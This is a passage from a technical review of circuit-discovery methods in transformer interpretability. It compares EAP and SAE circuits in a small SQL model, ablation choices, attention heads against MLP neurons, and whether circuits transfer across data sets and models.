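The remaining third would be the layer-1 MLP. With 10 heads and 846 MLP neurons, the formula gives 10.42% + 27.54% = 37.96%, and the published figure is 37.95%. Dividing by 4,096 neurons instead of 1,024 would give a total of 17.3%.

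The paper's "MLP neurons" are therefore almost certainly the 1,024 numbers that the MLP adds to the residual stream, rather than its hidden neurons. The circuit with 846 of them keeps 83% of the layer-0 MLP's output, and the one with 750 keeps 73%. The other four circuits keep all of it. The SAE route narrows down the heads in layer 0 but leaves that layer's MLP close to intact.

Deleting a hidden neuron removes one fixed vector from the MLP's output, whereas zeroing one output number removes a small part of every hidden neuron's contribution. The 178 numbers missing from the first of these circuits therefore do not correspond to 178 neurons that are unnecessary for the task.

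### Why the two sets of percentages are not comparable

The EAP test removed only heads and left both MLPs in place. The SAE test, as Harrasse and colleagues describe it, also removed from the MLPs whatever the circuit did not include. For the CS1-trained model, 14 heads with two complete MLPs scored 85.4% in the EAP test, while nine heads with one MLP scored 80.64% in the SAE test. The nine heads could easily be the better choice despite the lower score.

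On CS3 the order is reversed. The SAE circuit recovers 87.67% with ten heads, and the EAP circuit recovers 78.3% with 18 heads and more MLP. Perhaps the SAE route found better heads, or some of the components that only the EAP test left in place interfere with the task. The SAE test may also have left layer 1 intact after all. The published numbers are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

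The SAE circuits also lack a random comparison like the one Harrasse and colleagues ran for EAP. Since most of these circuits keep the whole layer-0 MLP, the obvious control is to keep that MLP and draw nine or ten layer-0 heads at random. If those sets also recovered about 80%, the MLP would explain most of the recovery. A fair comparison of EAP and SAEs would run the same test on the same number of heads from each, with both MLPs intact.

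### Do the heads change with the data?

The CS3-trained model is the best example because Harrasse and colleagues ran EAP on it with three data sets without changing its weights. EAP selected 12 layer-0 heads on CS1 and 10 each on CS2 and CS3. It selected seven heads on all three data sets: L0H1, L0H2, L0H3, L0H7, L0H11, L0H13 and L0H14.

Sets this large overlap a lot by chance, so this is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds. The table gives the Jaccard index for each pair of data sets, along with the value it would have if the overlap were exactly what chance predicts. These comparisons, and the chance figures in the rest of this section, were calculated from the published head lists and are not reported by Harrasse and colleagues.

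| Data sets compared | Layer 0 | Layer 0 by chance | Layer 1 | Layer 1 by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CS1 and CS2 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.25 |
| CS1 and CS3 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| CS2 and CS3 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.27 |

Two random sets of 12 and 10 heads from the 16 in layer 0 share 12 × 10 / 16 = 7.5 heads on average and together cover 14.5, so the chance value for CS1 and CS2 is 7.5 / 14.5 = 0.52. The real sets share eight heads and cover 14.

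The layer-1 selection is much more stable than the layer-0 selection. All six layer-1 heads selected on CS2 also appear in the sets for CS1 and CS3, compared with 1.3 heads expected in all three sets by chance. In layer 0, seven heads appear in all three sets, compared with 4.7 expected by chance. The layer-0 heads may vary more with the task, or EAP may select too many of them. Patterns are hard to detect when a method selects 12 of 16 heads.

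Changing the model but not the data has at least as large an effect. On CS1, the EAP sets for the CS1-trained and CS3-trained models have a Jaccard index of 0.54 in layer 0 and 0.44 in layer 1. So in layer 1, searching the same model on different data gives more similar heads than searching different models on the same data.

The SAE route gives steadier results. For the CS3-trained model, it selects the same ten layer-0 heads on CS1 and CS3, and on CS2 it drops only L0H9. L0H1, L0H3, L0H8, L0H10 and L0H13 appear in all six circuits, even though the circuits for CS4 and CS5 come from separately trained models. If the CS3-trained model is counted only once, using its CS3 circuit, the four models share six heads, while random sets of the same sizes would share 2.4 on average.

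CS4 and CS5 look slightly different from the rest. Both of their circuits include L0H2 and L0H6, which are in none of the other four, and both lack L0H14, which is in all of the others. These are the data sets with filters and joins, so the extra heads might help with these new kinds of query. But there is only one trained model for each, and Harrasse and colleagues did not run EAP on either because they expected it to take too much compute for little benefit.

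The SAE route selects heads partly by the size of their outputs, so it could be stable because it keeps returning heads that have had large outputs since the original training on stories, whether or not they form the SQL circuit. Running the same selection on story prompts would test this. If L0H1, L0H3, L0H8, L0H10 and L0H13 ranked highest again, they would be general-purpose early heads rather than a circuit for queries.

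In a finer SAE analysis of single kinds of token, Harrasse and colleagues list the four most important heads per layer for processing table names, writing table names and writing the columns to sort by. In layer 0, L0H1 always ranks first, and L0H8 and L0H10 are always in the top four. Synonyms in the request make almost no difference. In layer 1, the top head is L1H13 for the models trained on CS1 and CS2 but L1H6 for the one trained on CS3. The same few heads appear for both table names and sorting columns, which Harrasse and colleagues take to mean that the heads either have several jobs or use one mechanism to copy any kind of name.

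None of the EAP circuits includes L1H6, not even the one for CS3, the data set on which the SAE analysis ranks it first in its layer.

### Do the two routes agree?

Harrasse and colleagues argue that they do, at least in part. They report that the SAE circuits overlap with the EAP circuits consistently more than random circuits do, and they treat this as evidence that the SAE features line up with the model's real structure. The published lists of layer-0 heads give weaker support:

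| Trained on | Tested on | EAP heads | SAE heads | Shared | Expected by chance | Probability of sharing at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CS1 | CS1 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 4.5 | 2% |
| CS3 | CS1 | 12 | 10 | 7 | 7.5 | 88% |
| CS3 | CS2 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 5.6 | 18% |
| CS3 | CS3 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 6.25 | 97% |

Only the CS1-trained model shows agreement between the two routes that would be unusual for random sets of heads. Random sets would agree at least this much 2% of the time, but this is less striking because it is the best of four results. For the CS3-trained model, the two routes share fewer heads than expected by chance on two of the three data sets.

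The paper's overlap figures are 87.5%, 70%, 70% and 50%, which correspond to shared counts of 7, 7, 7 and 5 heads. The percentages don't all use the same denominator. The 70% for CS1 in the CS3-trained model is seven of the ten SAE heads, while the 70% for CS2 is seven of the ten EAP heads. As a share of the EAP heads, the CS1 figure would be 58%.

The reported random baselines for the four rows are 52.62%, 74.85%, 54.81% and 36.16%. In the second row, the random overlap is higher than the real one, which contradicts the claim of consistently higher agreement. The last row's baseline is too low, because any two sets of ten heads from a layer of 16 must share at least four heads, or 40%, and random sets share 62.5% on average. The random sets for that row must have been smaller than the circuit or drawn in some other way. Against a baseline of 62.5%, that row's overlap of 50% would also be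 below chance.

On a conference poster, Harrasse and colleagues conclude more cautiously that circuits are not uniquely identifiable and that their methods agree only about 60% of the time. Even this figure may overstate the agreement. In layer 0, random sets of the same sizes would overlap by 62.5% on average, calculated the same way as the paper's figures, compared with 69% for the real sets.

The two routes disagree about L0H11 and L0H12. EAP puts L0H11 at the front of all four of its lists, but only one of the six SAE circuits includes it. L0H12 is in every SAE circuit except the one for the CS1-trained model, and EAP never selects it. L0H1, L0H3 and L0H13 are the only heads that appear in every circuit from both routes, so they are the safest candidates. They still need direct tests, and patching every head exactly would also show whether L0H11 or L0H12 belongs in the circuit.

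### The smaller circuits they set aside

Harrasse and colleagues also tried replacing removed heads with their average output instead of zeros. This gave much smaller circuits:

| Trained on | Tested on | Heads kept | Recovered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CS1 | CS1 | L0H11, L0H3, L0H1, L0H8 | 93.68% |
| CS3 | CS1 | L0H11, L0H14, L0H3, L0H8, L0H2 | 93.8% |
| CS3 | CS2 | L0H11 | 99.0% |
| CS3 | CS3 | L0H11, L0H14, L0H3, L0H0, L0H13 | 73.43% |

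These heads come first in the paper's EAP lists for layer 0, in the same order. Harrasse and colleagues apparently added heads in order of rank and could stop much sooner with mean ablation than with zero ablation.

They reasonably left these circuits out of their main results because random sets of the same size did about as well. They also conclude that zero ablation is the more reliable way to find relevant components, while mean ablation is useful mainly for finding compact circuits. That conclusion is less well supported, because zeroing also removes the part of a head's output that is the same on every prompt. Sets chosen by EAP might beat random sets under zero ablation partly because they include the heads with the largest constant outputs. *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this*, a forum post on the larger model Gemma-2 2B, describes a similar conflict, in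 which the head that appears to drive an SAE feature depends on the kind of ablation used.

The 99.0% is itself suspicious. If the other 31 heads output only averages, L0H11 alone has to bring every table and column name to the place where the model writes it. If randomly chosen single heads do about as well, nearly any head could do the same. It seems more likely that the averages still contained information about the right names, or that the score was lenient. The paper does not describe which prompts were used for the heads' averages. Averaging over prompts with unrelated tables and columns, like the three-name prompts in the IOI work, would rule out the first explanation.

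### Sizes and layer numbers that do not match

The recovered accuracies in TinySQL and the circuit sizes in an appendix describe different circuits. The EAP circuits, with recovered accuracies of 85.4%, 97.6%, 74.6% and 78.3%, contain 14, 19, 16 and 18 of the model's 32 heads, or between 44% and 59%. The sizes in the appendix, 12.5%, 15.62%, 3.12% and 15.62%, belong to the mean-ablation circuits, which contain four, five, one and five heads. The poster's summary that minimal circuits use 12–30% of the model's components seems to be based partly on these smaller circuits, which TinySQL rejected.

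The SAE circuits also have two sets of sizes, 35–45% of the two-layer model in one table and 17–29% in another. For the CS3-trained model on CS1, the text gives an accuracy of 88.63% with 22.5% of the components, while the main tables give 85.71% with 37.95%. The paper swaps the sizes of the CS4 and CS5 circuits, which should be 34.83% and 44.79% respectively by the formula above. The CS2 circuit's size of 42.69% leaves out the layer-1 MLP, which the circuit supposedly keeps. Including it would raise the size to 76%.

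Layer numbering also varies. The tables of heads count from layer 0, but parts of the text count from 1, so the "layer 2" described as having a minor role is layer 1 in the tables. In an earlier version of the paper, Harrasse and colleagues placed the mean-ablation heads in "Layer1", and the published version moved them to layer 0. The published label must be right, because the heads match the start of the layer-0 lists and not the layer-1 lists.

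The results for the larger models need the same care. Since EAP found few useful heads there, Harrasse and colleagues kept all the heads in any layer where it had flagged one. In Qwen, they kept 14 of the 24 layers and recovered 71.6%, compared with 30.0% for random sets. In a Llama model, they kept 14 of the 16 layers and recovered 82%. The SAE route selects individual heads in Qwen and recovers 88.1%, but the published list contains 251 of the model's 336 heads (75%), while the text mentions a circuit with just 3.17% of the heads.

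Harrasse and colleagues call their circuits locally minimal, meaning that no single component can be removed. As evidence, they report the share of the model that each circuit uses, but even a small share would not show that every head is needed, and these shares are not especially small. Testing the 14-head circuit properly would take 14 more ablated versions of the model, each leaving out one of the heads, and testing every pair would take another 91.

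## Attention heads compared with MLP neurons

Most tests of a head selection, including those of the IOI circuit and the EAP circuits in the SQL model, leave every MLP in place. The score therefore depends partly on what the MLPs do with those heads' output, and ablating MLPs as well can lower it sharply.

### Four runs instead of one

Suppose a researcher has selected some heads and some MLP neurons. A fair comparison keeps the heads alone, the neurons alone, both, and neither, and ablates everything else in the same way each time. With invented numbers, the results might be:

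| Selected heads | Selected neurons | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ablated | Ablated | 0 |
| Intact | Ablated | 1 |
| Ablated | Intact | 0 |
| Intact | Intact | 4 |

The heads add 1 point without the neurons and 4 points with them. So the heads account for 25% of the performance if the researcher adds them first, and all of it if last.

The third row will often be zero whichever neurons the researcher selects. Suppose the clean and corrupted prompts end in the same token, and every head outputs its corrupted value. The first MLP at the last position then gets the same input as in the corrupted run, so it and every later MLP give the same output as in that run. The model produces the corrupted answer even if all its MLPs are intact, because MLPs can't move information from earlier tokens. A more informative test of neurons keeps every head and ablates only the unselected neurons, much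 as the usual test for heads keeps every MLP and ablates only the unselected heads.

In GPT-2 small, an attention head has 196,608 weights and an MLP neuron has 1,536, so one head has as many weights as 128 neurons. The 12 MLPs together have twice as many weights as the 144 heads. A "one-head circuit" that keeps every MLP therefore keeps about two-thirds of the weights in the model's layers.

### One head and all the MLPs

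Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, found circuits of this kind in models that had to close the parentheses in a line of code. After "print(str(str(245", for example, the model has to produce three closing parentheses, which its tokenizer treats as a single token. GPT-2 small always succeeds when the line needs one or two closing parentheses, succeeds 49% of the time when it needs three, and never succeeds when it needs four.

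For each prompt, the researchers made a corrupted version with an extra opening parenthesis. They patched each head separately at each token position and ranked these head-position pairs by the effect on the answer. Each circuit consists of the top-ranked pairs and every MLP. Faithfulness depends on how close the right token's logit comes to the highest logit, on a scale where the corrupted run scores 0 and the full model scores 1. The target was 0.9. The table gives the number of pairs in each circuit, with faithfulness in brackets:

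| Model | One parenthesis | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1 (0.96) | 1 (0.91) | 1,264 (0.90) |
| GPT-2 Medium | 15 (0.98) | 11 (0.91) | 3,454 (0.96) |
| Llama 2 7B | 9 (0.92) | 24 (0.96) | 50 (0.92) |

One head at one position is almost enough for the easiest subtask in GPT-2 small, if all 12 MLPs are present to process its output. The three-parenthesis prompt has about 13 tokens and therefore roughly 1,870 head-position pairs. The third circuit contains about two-thirds of these pairs, so it is hard to call it a circuit in any useful sense.

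GPT-2 small may have needed so many pairs because it performed poorly on three parentheses, but GPT-2 Medium was right 93% of the time and needed even more. The ranking may also have contributed, since it scores each pair separately and could put redundant heads near the bottom. We cannot tell from these results how much of any MLP is necessary for the task. Rai and colleagues kept the MLPs because searching through neurons with exact patching would have taken too much compute, and gradient-based estimates had not given them faithful circuits.

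Attention heads and MLP neurons can be compared by their direct effect on the output. In GPT-2 small, 11 heads favoured the right token at least 70% of the time on one subtask, and one head, L9H10, did so on two. Among neurons, 155 did so on one subtask and none on two. A neuron can only add a fixed vector, scaled up or down, so it always favours the same tokens unless its activation changes sign. The activation of one neuron in CodeLlama does change sign, averaging −1.04 when the answer is one parenthesis and 1.29 when it is four. GPT-2's activation function never goes below about −0.17, so its neurons can reverse their effect only weakly.

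Rai and colleagues also tried to improve the models by amplifying the best units. In GPT-2 XL, amplifying five heads raised accuracy on three parentheses from 0% to 100%, while amplifying 60 neurons had no effect. However, the comparison is uneven, because 60 neurons have fewer than half as many weights as a single head. Amplification is also a poor test of whether a head belongs to a circuit. Amplifying ten heads with strong direct effects raised GPT-2 Medium's accuracy on four parentheses to about 100%, but also amplifying five circuit heads at earlier token positions cut it to 4%. Those five could still be necessary, because a later head may depend on their output being a particular size.

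### Heads that fetch a year and MLPs that compare it

The year-comparison task from earlier sections gives a clearer division of labour. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, prompted GPT-2 small with text such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". They measured the total probability of two-digit endings above the start year's (here 32) minus the total for all others. This difference averaged 81.7% across start years. The corrupted prompts change the start year to one ending in 01, so almost any ending becomes valid.

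Path patching backwards from the output first found the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 and one head, L9H1. Continuing back from those MLPs added L5H1, L5H5, L6H9, L7H10, L8H8 and L8H11. When the rest of the model received corrupted inputs, the circuit scored 72.7%, or 89% of the full model's score. When the circuit was corrupted and the rest was left intact, the score fell to −36.6%.

At the last position, the seven heads attend to the start year and raise the score of that same year, which is itself a wrong answer. The MLPs then turn "32" into a preference for anything later. Those in layers 9 and 10 favour all later years, while the one in layer 11 favours roughly the next 50. Hanna and colleagues separated each MLP's direct effect on the output from its effect through later MLPs:

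| MLP | Drop when its direct effect is corrupted | Drop when its effect through later MLPs is corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 | 14% | 39% |
| Layer 9 | 28% | 32% |
| Layer 10 | 56% | 16% |

The MLP in layer 11 can act only directly on the output. Alternative circuits of similar size performed very badly if they shared no heads or no MLPs with this circuit. Once at least one route from the start year to the output was intact, each additional shared component improved performance, and MLPs improved it most. Someone who selected only heads would find the components that deliver the year but miss the MLPs that make the comparison.

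Hanna and colleagues next patched the direct effect of each of the 3,072 neurons in the layer-10 MLP. Most had almost no effect, and no single neuron could make the comparison. If $a_n(y)$ is neuron $n$'s activation for start year $y$, and $w_n(z)$ is the fixed amount by which the neuron raises the score of ending $z$ per unit of activation, the neurons in a set $S$ contribute

$$\sum_{n \in S} a_n(y)\, w_n(z)$$

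A single neuron produces the same pattern across endings for every start year, and only the size of the pattern changes. A comparison needs a cut-off that moves from 32 to 33 when the start year does, which takes several neurons with different patterns. Together, the ten most important neurons roughly made the comparison, and adding more sharpened it.

The MLPs' role can look different depending on whether the unit is a neuron or a learned feature. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* broke the same model's MLPs into 589,824 learned features. Some resembled the neurons, but one was active only for start years ending in 06 to 14, and another only for 11. These two features look more like entries in a lookup table than parts of a general comparison. However, Goodfire chose its features from a single prompt about the year 1711, which would favour features specialised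 for numbers near 11.

None of the seven heads is in layers 0 to 4, but early layers may still be necessary. The test gave the selected heads their normal inputs, so all the earlier processing behind those inputs stayed intact.

### Pruning heads and neurons together

In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) searched the whole model for this task, using learned masks like those described earlier. They trained masks on attention blocks, MLP blocks, single heads and single neurons all at once. Switching off a block also switches off everything in it. A masked unit takes its value from the corrupted prompt.

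For comparing years, the method kept nine of the 144 heads and 3,366 of the 36,864 neurons:

| Layer | Heads kept (of 12) | MLP neurons kept (of 3,072) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 895 |
| 1 | 0 | 569 |
| 2–5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 382 |
| 9 | 1 | 481 |
| 10 | 0 | 619 |
| 11 | 0 | 420 |

The late MLPs are in the same four layers that Hanna and colleagues found by hand. The numbers of heads in layers 7, 8 and 9 also match, although the table gives only counts, so the heads themselves could differ. Most of the new information is about the early layers. The circuit includes three heads and 895 neurons in layer 0, and 569 neurons but no heads in layer 1. A search limited to heads would miss these neurons and find nothing in layer 1.

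Layers 2 to 5 are empty, but they still run with values from the corrupted prompt, so the result shows only that they don't need information about the start year.

The circuit, which left out 91% of the neurons, was right on 99.2% of test prompts and had a KL divergence of 0.048 from the full model. An edge-pruning circuit that kept every MLP had a divergence of 0.044, so removing the neurons did little harm. Haider and colleagues count an MLP as kept if any route through it survives, so the edge-pruning result doesn't show that every neuron was necessary.

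The accuracy measure compares the probability of endings more than ten years after the start with that of endings more than ten years before it. The gap is meant to stop a circuit from succeeding by always predicting a high number, but a circuit that always output 99 would still be right for every start year below 89. The low KL divergence is better evidence that this circuit does more than always predict a high number.

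The balance between heads and neurons depends on the task. For matching pronouns to names, the method kept 32 heads and MLP neurons in only three layers. For IOI, it kept 34 heads and 9,735 neurons, about 26% of the total. The IOI circuit has no heads in layers 2, 4 or 8, so it lacks both previous-token heads and two of the four S-inhibition heads that Wang and colleagues identified. The circuit was right on 95.8% of prompts, but its KL divergence of 0.466 is not far below the 0.69 that guessing between the two names would give. Either this version of the task needs less of the published circuit, or the masks selected a different mechanism that also gives the right answer.

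### A hundred neurons with every head intact

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, selected only neurons when studying subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers like", for instance, the verb should be "does", not "do". They ranked neurons on 300 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural. Then, on 40 new pairs, they mean-ablated every neuron they had not selected.

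About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb. A circuit of about 200 neurons, chosen by relevance patching (RelP), did nearly as well as the full model, and removing it left almost none of the behaviour. This count treats the same neuron at two token positions as two units, and the model has about 459,000 neurons at every position.

The choice of unit explains a lot of this. The researchers also tried selecting the numbers that each MLP adds to the residual stream, which the TinySQL paper appears to have counted as neurons. Those circuits had to be about 100 times larger. Each hidden neuron goes through its own non-linear function, which favors individually meaningful neurons during training. The output numbers have no such function, so one useful direction can spread over all of them.

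The test ablates only neurons, so the attention heads can still carry the subject's number to the verb. The figure of a hundred neurons therefore needs the same qualification as the one-head parenthesis circuit, because in both cases the researcher leaves all components of the other type intact.

Another problem with selecting from thousands of small units is that the errors from ablating them can cancel. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4, and 20 neurons lie outside the circuit. Ablating any one of the first ten raises the difference by 1, and ablating any one of the other ten lowers it by 1. Ablating all 20 together leaves it at 4, so the circuit looks perfect even though each of those neurons affects the logit difference.

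A good test is to ablate random subsets of the neurons outside the circuit. If each of the 20 neurons in this example has a 50% chance of removal, the logit difference has a standard deviation of 2.2 around its average of 4. If the neurons were irrelevant, it would hardly change. The effects of heads can also cancel out, but a search over 36,864 neurons can find far more combinations that do so than a search over 144 heads.

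The joint-pruning circuits are at greater risk than those of Arora and colleagues of relying on ablation effects that cancel out. Joint pruning trains 55,465 mask parameters in GPT-2 small on at most 200 prompts, explicitly to produce the right output. Arora and colleagues just take the highest-scoring neurons, and removing those neurons destroys the behaviour, which cancellation among the other neurons would not explain. They also changed the activation of a single neuron on 50 questions about state capitals. For most of the questions, this changed the top answer from the capital to the state. That test leaves all the other neurons free to respond, so it doesn't depend on thousands of ablations cancelling out.

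### Circuits that recur and circuits that are specific

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the comparison of EAP-IG and RelP mentioned earlier, Li and Subramani measured how much circuits vary from prompt to prompt and from task to task. They used five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters: two versions each of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, and one Qwen3 model. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions.

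They ran everything with two kinds of unit. In the first version, the units were heads and whole MLP blocks, between 234 and 1,188 per model. In the second, they were single MLP neurons, between 229,376 and 350,208. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the top 10% of units as that prompt's circuit $C_i$. The task's circuit $S$ contains every unit that appears in at least half of these. Reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit that the task circuit covers:

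$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{i=1}^{1000} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

To measure specificity, they removed each task's circuit by zero ablation and recorded the drop in accuracy on all six tasks. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the drop on task $A$ after removing task $B$'s circuit, the specificity gap for task $A$ is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \ne A} \Delta_A^B$$

For example, if removing the addition circuit lowers the addition score by 50 points, and removing the other five circuits lowers it by 20 points on average, the gap is 30 points.

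| Measure | Scoring method | Heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse | RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Average specificity gap | EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Average specificity gap | RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks are similar across prompts, but removing the circuit for one task does about as much damage as removing the circuit for another. Neuron circuits vary much more from prompt to prompt, yet the few neurons that recur matter mainly for their own task, except in IOI, where removing the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Mean ablation gave similar results, with average gaps of 1.6 points for heads and 6.9 points for MLP blocks.

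Features learned by sparse autoencoders did not combine the advantages of attention heads and MLP neurons. In Gemma 2 2B, the features recurred only slightly more often than neurons, and their average specificity gap was 28.3% of the model's normal accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neurons.

Li and Subramani conclude that heads and MLP blocks are too coarse to isolate what is special about a task, while neurons are too fine to describe the task in general. The evidence is much stronger for MLP blocks than for heads. The EAP-IG circuits in the Gemma models were nearly all MLP blocks. In Gemma 2 2B, each prompt's circuit has about 23 of the model's 234 components, and only 26 of the 234 are MLP blocks. Any two sets of 23 blocks from the same 26 must share at least 20, so high reuse and low specificity are almost guaranteed in these models.

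Li and Subramani also used matched random controls, but a circuit with about 20 of the 26 MLP blocks leaves only about six others to draw controls from.

In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appeared in the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks, half of those in the model, and only three were attention heads, out of 672, so the heads may be much more task-specific than the combined figures suggest. Of the three heads, L4H10 mostly attends to the start of the text, and the other two attend to relevant words whatever the task. Removing the components of the addition circuit that were not shared with another task's circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and 25% on the other tasks. This version of the test used only components that appeared in every prompt's circuit.

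The two kinds of unit also differ in how much is removed. One MLP block in Llama 3.2 3B contains 8,192 neurons, while a neuron circuit at the median reuse of 3.9% need contain only about 900 neurons. Removing several whole blocks could damage every task so badly that no difference between tasks remains. A fairer comparison would remove the same number of weights each time, or choose circuit sizes so that removing each circuit does equal damage to its own task.

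### What may not carry over to small models

GPT-2 small has 156 heads and MLP blocks in total, so the top 10% is about 16 components, and its 12 MLP blocks could fill three-quarters of the circuit. In the two-layer SQL model, the top 10% of 34 components is three. If heads and MLP blocks were ranked together, reuse would depend heavily on whether the scoring method favours MLPs. Another reason to rank them separately is that, in GPT-2 small, the simplest gradient estimate is reliable for attention outputs but poor for MLP outputs.

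Neurons may also behave differently between models. Arora and colleagues suggest that newer MLP designs, which multiply two signals together in each neuron, make it easier to store many features without mixing them. The Llama, Gemma and Qwen models have this design, while GPT-2 does not. A few neurons can matter a lot in GPT-2 small too, as with the ten that roughly compare years, but a smaller model has fewer neurons to share among its tasks, so each may have to serve more of them. A model trained mainly on one task, like the SQL model, might instead have whole heads and MLPs devoted to that task.

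These possibilities are easy to test in GPT-2 small, where Haider and colleagues already have circuits for IOI, pronouns and comparing years. Removing each circuit's heads and measuring performance on all three tasks would take nine tests, and doing the same with its neurons would take another nine.

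## Whether the same heads are selected on other data sets and in retrained models

A second search rarely selects exactly the same heads as the first. It may use new prompts of the same kind, a different form of the task, a different task, or a retrained model. Any of these changes can reduce the overlap between the two sets of heads, so we can't tell the cause from a low overlap alone.

### Telling the causes apart

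Suppose a search selects eight heads in a 32-head model. Two random sets of eight would share 8 × 8 / 32 = 2 heads on average and cover 14, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.14. The other results here are invented:

| Comparison | Heads shared | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Two random sets | 2 | 0.14 |
| Same data set, fresh prompts | 6 | 0.60 |
| Different data set | 5 | 0.45 |

Using a different data set changed three of the eight heads, but using new prompts alone changed two. The difference is one head, and with a few more repeats, new prompts alone might well change three.

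The next step is to test each set of heads on the other data set. If the heads selected on data set A recover as much on B as the heads selected on B, the differences between the two lists hardly matter for the task, even if the lists overlap little. Both sets need to be scored on B, since a drop in the score of A's set from A to B could just mean that B is harder.

When the same heads are selected for two different tasks, it also helps to remove them and measure performance on an unrelated task, because nearly every task might need those heads. Head numbers don't carry over to a retrained model, so researchers have to match heads by what they do before comparing the lists of selected heads.

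### One task with rare and common words

Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were. Each prompt had five words, a target word, ten other words and then the same five words again. The model had to produce the target. All the words in a prompt came from one of four frequency bands or from a control mix of all four. The bands were based on word counts in the Pythia models' training text. Every band contained only lowercase words and had the same spread of word lengths.

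They ran ACDC on three fresh samples of prompts for each of the five conditions in each of five models, which gave 75 circuits. The table shows the average overlap between circuits and their average accuracy:

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
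| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

Changing the band lowers the overlap in every model. The drop is statistically reliable but tiny compared with the disagreement between repeated searches on a single band. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% of a band's connections appeared in all three searches, yet circuits from different searches were about equally accurate on each other's prompts. Someone who ran only one search per band would see an overlap of 0.37 and might conclude that the model handles rare and common words differently.

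In the four models above 70 million parameters, a core of connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. The smaller core of connections that appeared in all five conditions recovered 67% of the performance in Pythia-160M and only 14% in Pythia-1.4B.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also tried to test the connections that differ between bands by adding one band's connections to the all-band core and measuring the gain in accuracy. In Pythia-1.4B, the gain was 75.6 percentage points on the same band and 73.3 on the others, compared with 1 point for random connections. They describe the added connections as ones found in a single condition, but they probably added everything in the circuit outside the core, because in all five models the same-band gain equals the whole accuracy gap between the core and the complete circuit. The result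 is good evidence that complete circuits transfer, but it doesn't isolate the connections unique to one band.

These circuits consist of connections, so the heads involved may be more stable than the overlap suggests. The all-band core includes 48–91% of the circuits' components, depending on the model. In Pythia-1B it includes every head the researchers labelled an induction head, and in Pythia-410M seven of the eight.

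They also built a case where transfer should fail, since a method that always found transfer would be no use. They trained small four-layer transformers on a task in which the opening token determines whether to copy a word from the prompt or recall a memorised pairing. In six of these models, removing heads damaged the copying and removing MLPs damaged the recall. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79, while circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, not far above the 0.14 expected by chance. When a circuit for one rule was tested on the other, it chose the right one of two answers 58% of the time.

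### Variants of one task

Rai and colleagues, in their work on data-driven circuit discovery, changed the form of the task as well as its vocabulary. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks: IOI, recalling which object is in which box, addition, and continuing a repeated sequence. One IOI variant has three names instead of two, another replaces the names with "Person X" and "Person Y", and another adds a sentence before the question. Using GPT-2 small and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, they compared only variants that differ in one respect.

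For each variant, they kept the 5% of connections with the highest EAP-IG scores. If $f(C_i, D_j)$ is the faithfulness of variant $i$'s circuit on variant $j$'s test prompts, the transfer from $i$ to $j$ fails when

$$f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j) > \max(\varepsilon_i, \varepsilon_j)$$

Here $\varepsilon_i$ is the noise level for variant $i$. The researchers resampled the variant's 200 test prompts twice, recorded the difference between the two faithfulness scores, and repeated this 2,000 times. The noise level is the 95th percentile of these differences, and its median across variants was 0.056.

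| Task | Transfers both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All 136 pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The box task accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Many of its pairs come from eight variants with questions about different positions in the same list. In the Qwen model, the circuit found on questions about the first box scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth, compared with 0.93 for the circuit found on the eighth. The eighth box's circuit scored 1.22 on questions about the first box, higher than the 0.80 scored by the first box's own circuit.

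One-way transfer like this is hard to interpret. The eighth box might need everything the first one needs and something more, or the two might have partly different mechanisms. The seven pairs that fail both ways are better evidence of different mechanisms, although some of the failures are small. In one, the score is 0.92 against 0.98, with a noise level of 0.053.

Overlap predicted transfer poorly. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transfer both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transfer one way and 0.45 for pairs that transfer neither way. Searches on separate halves of the same variant's prompts had an index of 0.58, and random sets of this size would have 0.026. An index of 0.55 is therefore close to what repeating the search would give, yet a transfer failed in most of these pairs.

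### How both results can hold

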